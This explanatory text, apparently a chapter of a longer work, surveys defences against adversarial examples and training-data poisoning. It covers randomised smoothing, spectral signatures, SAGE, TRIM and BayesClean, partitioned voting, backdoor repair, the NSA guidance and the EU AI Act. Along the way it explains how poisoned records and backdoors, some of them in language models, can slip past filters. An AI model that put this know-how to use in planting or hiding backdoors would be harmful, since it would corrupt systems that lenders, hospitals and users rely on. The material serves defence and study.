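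The best defences do better but still fail on many altered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same set of attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% when each pixel could change by up to 8 levels. The best undefended model reached 99.5% on unaltered pictures, so the defended one made about 13 times as many errors on them. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the defended CIFAR-10 models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

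Computing time is another problem. Creating one adversarial example can take dozens of passes through the network, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the test pictures. Adversarial training creates new examples throughout training. With ten attack steps per example, it needs roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### A guarantee from random noise

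High accuracy against known attacks does not rule out a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given result. One of the most widely used is *randomised smoothing*, which makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the model chooses most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, above one half, no change shorter than

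R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The attacker gains votes fastest if a straight boundary separates the classes. In that case, a vote share of p means the boundary is exactly R away from the original input, and the winning class keeps its majority until the altered input crosses that boundary.

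With σ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes, R is 0.32. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8 levels out of 255 moves the picture a distance of 1.74, more than five times the guaranteed limit. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes pictures harder to recognise. The value of p must also be estimated from a sample of votes. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all agree, they support an R of only about 0.62 at 99.9% confidence, and every prediction then takes 1,000 runs of the model.

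### Features that are costly to fake

Limits on pixel changes mean little for a loan application, where the cost of each change matters instead. A lender can rely more on income confirmed by an employer than on income the applicant reports, and can drop fields that anyone can alter for a few dollars. Virus Bulletin describes similar proposals for spam filters to ignore common words, or to treat words as neutral if a spammer could easily guess that the recipient uses them.

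This defence also reduces accuracy, because the easily altered features help predict what honest people will do. The comparison by Nastl and Hardt, which favoured using every feature, did not include people trying to mislead the model. Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how many applicants would game the score and how much each wrong approval costs.

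## Which defences against poisoning work, and where do they fail?

Defences against poisoning work best on false records that look unusual, and many fail when the attacker makes the records look ordinary. A defender can keep false records out of the training data, limit their influence during training, or look for damage in the finished model. Taking a vote among separately trained models can guarantee that poisoning won't change individual predictions, whatever the false records look like, but only if there are very few false records.

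### Keeping false records out

The first defence is ordinary data security. The US National Security Agency set out the main steps in *AI Data Security* (2025), produced with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. An organisation should log where its data came from, restrict who can change it, and store cryptographic hashes that reveal any alteration. Anyone who revises the data should sign the new version digitally. If the database fails a certificate check before a training run, staff should abort the run and search for changes.

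These steps would expose an outsider who broke into the lender's archive and swapped labels. They would not catch data that was already misleading when it arrived, because a signature shows only who supplied a record. The ring of fraudsters in the earlier example took out real loans and repaid them, so each of their records would have a valid signature and a true history.

Good records of origin also help after an attack, because the defender can remove everything that one source supplied. With the same records, the defender can test how much each source affects the model. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, so a hospital could train 59 models, each without one contributor's records, and check whether any of them recommends very different doses. The test could miss an attack by several contributors working together.

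For data from the web, the agencies suggest using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. Sites such as Wikipedia could copy their pages in random order, or hold edits until someone has reviewed them. The agencies call filtering malicious data at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

Some of the agencies' other advice is less reliable. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, which should reduce general damage. But in experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned documents however much clean text there was. The agencies also suggest that abrupt changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift, but an attacker could make poisoning look like drift by adding false records slowly.

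### What does the law require?

The European Union will legally require some predictive models to be protected against poisoning. Its AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among them. Article 15(5), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5*, requires these systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and evasion.

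An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model that a private lender puts into service before the first date will fall under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

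Article 15(5) doesn't name a particular defence. Technical standards should provide more detail. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), once the EU has officially published a standard, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the law. A draft cybersecurity standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, covers poisoning, but its description of the subject largely repeats the act's wording.

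### Filters for unusual records

The simplest filter averages the features of each class and discards records that are too far from that average, on the assumption that false records will be far away. Müller and colleagues used neither this filter nor a related one because the filters' inventors, Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, had found in 2017 that both could leave a collection of film reviews open to attack.

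Distance from the average is a weak test for poisoned records when there are many features. Suppose each record has 1,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a clean record from the average is then about 1,000, give or take 45. If an attacker shifts a record by five standard deviations in one direction, its squared distance rises by only about 25, which is well within the normal variation.

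*Spectral signatures*, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed in 2018, look for the direction instead. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the features it computes for each example.
2. Within each class, subtract the average features.
3. Find the direction in which the remaining values vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its value in that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.

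If a share ε of a class is poisoned and the attacker has shifted those examples by a distance d in one direction, the variance in that direction is

1 + ε(1−ε)d²

With ε = 10% and d = 5, the variance along the direction separating poisoned from honest examples is 3.25, compared with 1 in every other direction. In a class of many thousands of examples, the method should find that direction. The poisoned examples will then score about 21 on average and the honest ones about 1.25.

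If d is only 1, the variance is 1.09, which hardly stands out. If some unpoisoned photographs were taken at night and this gives a variance of 2 in another direction, the method will choose that direction and discard night photographs.

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested SPECTRE, a later refinement of this approach, on four backdoor attacks whose poisoned examples were correctly labelled. SPECTRE cut one attack's success rate from 91% to 12%, but another still succeeded 90% of the time. Han and colleagues also note that filters which start with no confirmed examples tend to discard much clean data. Working with language models, Draganov and colleagues found that some poison survived filtering by defenders who knew exactly how the attack worked.

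### Learning from a few confirmed fakes

Many defences compare the training data with a trusted set of examples that someone has checked and found clean. This set may need hundreds or thousands of examples, and a mistake in it can seriously weaken the defence. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which one detector did worse than random choice when a single image in its trusted set of 100 was poisoned.

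SAGE uses a much smaller set that includes confirmed fakes. The researchers first train a network on a separate collection of images so that similar pictures get similar features. In the main test on CIFAR-10, the verified set has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. For every other training image, SAGE calculates

g = Σ gⱼ·exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the image's similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much extra weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if g is at least 0.5. For example, if τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisoned images and 0.6 to the 20 clean ones, each poisoned image counts about 49 times as much as each clean one. That makes g 0.83, so SAGE removes the image.

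The table shows results for gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and changes of up to 16 levels per pixel. EPIC drops images that affect training differently from the others. Deep k-NN drops images whose labels differ from those of most of the images similar to them. Meta-Sift ranks all the images and drops the 1,000 most suspicious.

| Defence | Attack success | Images removed | Poisoned images among them |
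|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 1,000 | 51 |

SAGE was by far the best at finding the poisoned images. The attack's success rates are harder to interpret, because the attack nearly stopped working with deep k-NN even though that defence left 461 of the 500 poisoned images in place. Test accuracy also fell by about five percentage points with deep k-NN, although the defence had removed less than half a percent of the images. Something else probably differed between the defended and undefended training runs, and that difference may account for part of SAGE's success too.

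SAGE was less effective against the four backdoors, which still worked between 13% and 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more. One other filter, FLARE, reduced all four success rates further, but the networks it produced classified only about half of normal pictures correctly.

The method assumes that the confirmed fakes resemble the other fakes. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective, and Han and colleagues have not tested the method against such an attack. The defender also has to find the first two fakes. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a defender picking at random must examine an average of 200 to come across two, and may not recognise them. In the 2023 study, professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this kind.

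### Trimming the data during training

Other defences use the model being trained to decide which records to ignore. For regression, the best known is TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced together with their attack on warfarin doses. The defender starts with N records and assumes that p of them are false. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick N − p records at random and fit the model to them.
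2. Calculate the model's error on all N records.
3. Keep the N − p records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops changing.

In the earlier example, 1,000 honest records lie on the line y = x, and an attacker adds twenty false records at (1, 0). The first fit has a slope of about 0.95. The false records therefore have errors of about 0.95, while no honest record has an error above roughly 0.05. TRIM drops the false records, and the slope returns to 1.

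Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage, and the argument is short. Let there be n honest records and αn false ones, and let L be the average squared error of a model fitted to the honest records alone. The best possible solution chooses the n records and the model that give the smallest total error. Choosing the n honest records is one of its options, so its total error is at most nL. At least (1−α)n of the chosen records are honest, so the average error on those is at most

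L / (1−α)

With one false record for every five honest ones, α is 0.2 and the limit is 1.25 times L. The limit does not cover any honest records that TRIM has discarded. TRIM may not find the best possible solution, but in most of the paper's experiments its error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's.

The defender also has to guess p. If the guess in the line example is 10 instead of 20, ten false records remain and the slope is 385/395, or about 0.975. If the guess is too high, TRIM removes the false records and then the honest ones that fit worst. Müller and colleagues poisoned three real datasets at a rate of 4% and tried guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the guess was right and rose on either side.

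Their solution, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses at how much of the data is poisoned and measures the training error each time. In the line example, the total squared error is 19.0 if TRIM drops no records, 9.7 if it drops ten, and 0 if it drops twenty or more. iTrim stops at the first guess after which the error hardly falls. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, iTrim brought the median of the models' average errors back to 8.51 milligrams a week, almost the same as without poison. On 26 datasets, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. The false records in these tests all had extreme answers, which create a sharp bend in the training error that false records close to the genuine data would not.

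Sever, a method by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, works with many kinds of model. It trains the model, calculates the gradient of the loss for each record, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes the records that stand out in that direction and trains again. Sever is much like spectral signatures, but it uses gradients, which measure how each record would change the model. Its guarantee requires that the gradients of unpoisoned records not vary too much.

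### When the defence makes the model worse

TRIM can fail even when the defender knows exactly how many records are false. In the earlier stealthy version of the line example, the honest values of y vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 376 false records at (1, 0.9) lower the slope to 0.951. The false records are then 0.051 from the fitted line, closer than about 60% of the honest ones. TRIM drops the 376 records with the largest errors, all of which are honest.

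The next fit is worse because the false records now make up a larger share of the data. I calculate that the slope in this example settles at about 0.91, further from the true value of 1 than it would be without a defence. The limit that Jagielski and colleagues proved still holds, but only for the honest records that TRIM kept.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that TRIM, Huber regression and Sever often backfired in the same way on real data when the attack was stealthy enough. Even when the attacker did not try to hide, some defences helped only at low poison rates, such as below 15%. At higher rates, the false records moved the model so far that honest records could have larger errors than the false ones.

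In response, they designed BayesClean, which doesn't need a guess of the poison rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every record. It keeps records close to the prediction, flags those further away for inspection and rejects the furthest. In the experiments, it rejected the flagged records too. If poisoned records conflict with the honest data, the model fits worse and its estimate of the noise rises. This widens the band of accepted values, so BayesClean discards fewer honest records than a method that always removes a fixed number.

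In a demonstration on artificial data, TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they made up about 24% of the total, even though it was given their number. BayesClean still removed them at 30%. On the four real datasets, BayesClean did better than most other defences when the poison rate was above 20–30%, and about as well as them at lower rates when the poison was obvious. It was less successful at protecting neural networks, which were sometimes less accurate with the defence than without it.

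The attacker in these tests did not know about BayesClean. An attacker who knew about it could place false records just inside the band. A defence called DUTI also performed well on most of the datasets, but it had the separate advantage of a small trusted set to compare with the training data.

### A guarantee from voting

Certified defences do not depend on recognising false records. One of the simplest is partitioned voting, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and decides each new case by a vote among their predictions.

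Suppose there are 101 models, and 70 vote to approve a loan while 31 vote to refuse it. Each record belongs to only one model's part of the training data, so inserting or deleting a record can change at most one vote. After 19 changes, the worst possible result is 51 to 50, and the lender still approves the loan. A twentieth could make it 50 to 51. The lender would therefore have approved the loan without the attack too, provided that the attacker inserted or deleted no more than 19 records in total.

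The rule that assigns records to parts must depend only on the record itself, for example on a hash of its contents. If the lender dealt out the records in order, one insertion could shift all the later records into different parts and affect every model. Training must also produce the same model from the same data. Altering a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so it can affect two models.

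NSA and its partners also recommend combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. This is true only if the models learn from different data. If all 101 models trained on the same poisoned file, each could learn the same backdoor.

Training each model on separate data makes it weaker. The lender has 8,000 training loans, so each model would learn from about 79, and rare patterns might be missing from most parts. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's method was about 70% accurate with 50 models and 56% with 250, whereas an ordinary network can exceed 90%. With 50 models, it could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against nine inserted images, less than 0.02% of the training set. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn from a few examples, it could guarantee at least half against just over 500 inserted images, with a training set of 60,000.

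Even a vote of 101 to 0 is safe against only 50 changes, or 0.6% of the lender's training loans. The crooked broker in the earlier example planted 100 false loans. That attack might still fail, since each model would be trained on only a few of the false loans, but the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also covers only whether an attack can change a prediction, and the prediction may have been wrong without one.

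### Repairing a model after training

Sometimes the defender has only the finished model, perhaps because a contractor trained it. A clean test set can reveal general damage, but detecting a backdoor requires other methods.

*Trigger search* looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a chosen answer for almost any input. A well-known version, Neural Cleanse (2019), repeats the search for each possible answer and looks for an answer that needs an unusually small change. In a digit classifier with the white-square backdoor, a patch of about nine pixels is enough to get almost any digit classified as a 0, while getting every digit classified as a 3 would normally take a much larger change. The search follows the model's gradients, so it doesn't need to try hundreds of thousands of possible squares one by one.

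Searching for a trigger assumes that the trigger is small and the same for every input. A faint pattern across the whole picture may not stand out, and a targeted attack has no trigger to find. The search can also raise false alarms, since a small picture of a tennis ball can change an unpoisoned network's answer. If a model only approves or refuses loans, the search has just two answers to compare.

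*Pruning* removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found such neurons in their traffic-sign network. But an attacker who controls training can make the same neurons handle both the trigger and normal inputs, as Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg showed in 2018. They recommended pruning the network, then training it further on clean data.

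The loan example shows why further training alone may not remove a backdoor. The backdoor there is a weight of 6 on amounts ending in 37, and training on clean loans with other amounts has no effect on that weight. A penalty on large weights would shrink it, but with a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.0005, halving it would take about 140,000 steps. In a deep network, the trigger shares weights with ordinary features, so training on clean data can disrupt the backdoor, though results vary. One of Souly and colleagues' language-model backdoors faded with further training, while the one planted by Hu and colleagues survived several later stages of training.

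The repair is much easier if the lender has identified the trigger. The lender can add the trigger to unpoisoned loan records, keep their true labels and train the model on them, which gives it the counterexamples that the attacker left out.

*Audits* look for suspicious behaviour without searching for a particular trigger. An auditor can ask a language model many questions about its preferences or have another model interrogate it. Draganov and colleagues found that such audits sometimes detected poison that filters had missed, but were less reliable when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger.

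### Who else does the filter remove?

Many filters look for records that are rare or that the model predicts badly. Honest records from small groups often fit that description.

Suppose 200 of the lender's 8,000 training loans went to people with no credit history, and 180 of them repaid. In the rest of the archive, borrowers with similar features usually defaulted, so an early version of the model makes large errors on these repayments. It also makes large errors on the broker's false loans, because they combine a bad risk with the label "repaid". If the lender discards the 240 loans (3%) with the largest errors, 150 of them might be honest repayments from this group. The group would be left with 30 repaid loans and 20 defaults, so its apparent repayment rate would fall from 90% to 60%.

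The harm would barely show in the model's overall accuracy, which would fall by at most 2.25 percentage points even if the model then wrongly refused all 180 people who repaid. If the lender had filtered the test loans in the same way, most of those errors would not appear in the test.

Filtering also conflicts with methods for correcting shortcuts. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong, while TRIM discards such examples. In the bird pictures, a model that follows the background makes its largest errors on the 5% of pictures where the background doesn't match the bird. A filter that removed them would leave a training set in which the background always matches. In experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, training on such data roughly halved worst-group accuracy.

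SAGE provides some direct evidence of the problem, although its groups were classes of images, not groups of people. SAGE wrongly removed about 180–220 clean images when the verified clean images covered every class equally, and about 1,500–2,200 when the researchers chose the verified images at random, which could leave some classes with few or none.

A lender can reduce the harm by including every group in its verified set and comparing how many records the filter removes from each. It could also have staff check flagged loans against bank statements before deleting the loan records, though this would not expose fraudsters who actually repaid. Exempting small groups from the filter would protect their records, but an attacker could then make false loans appear to come from those groups.
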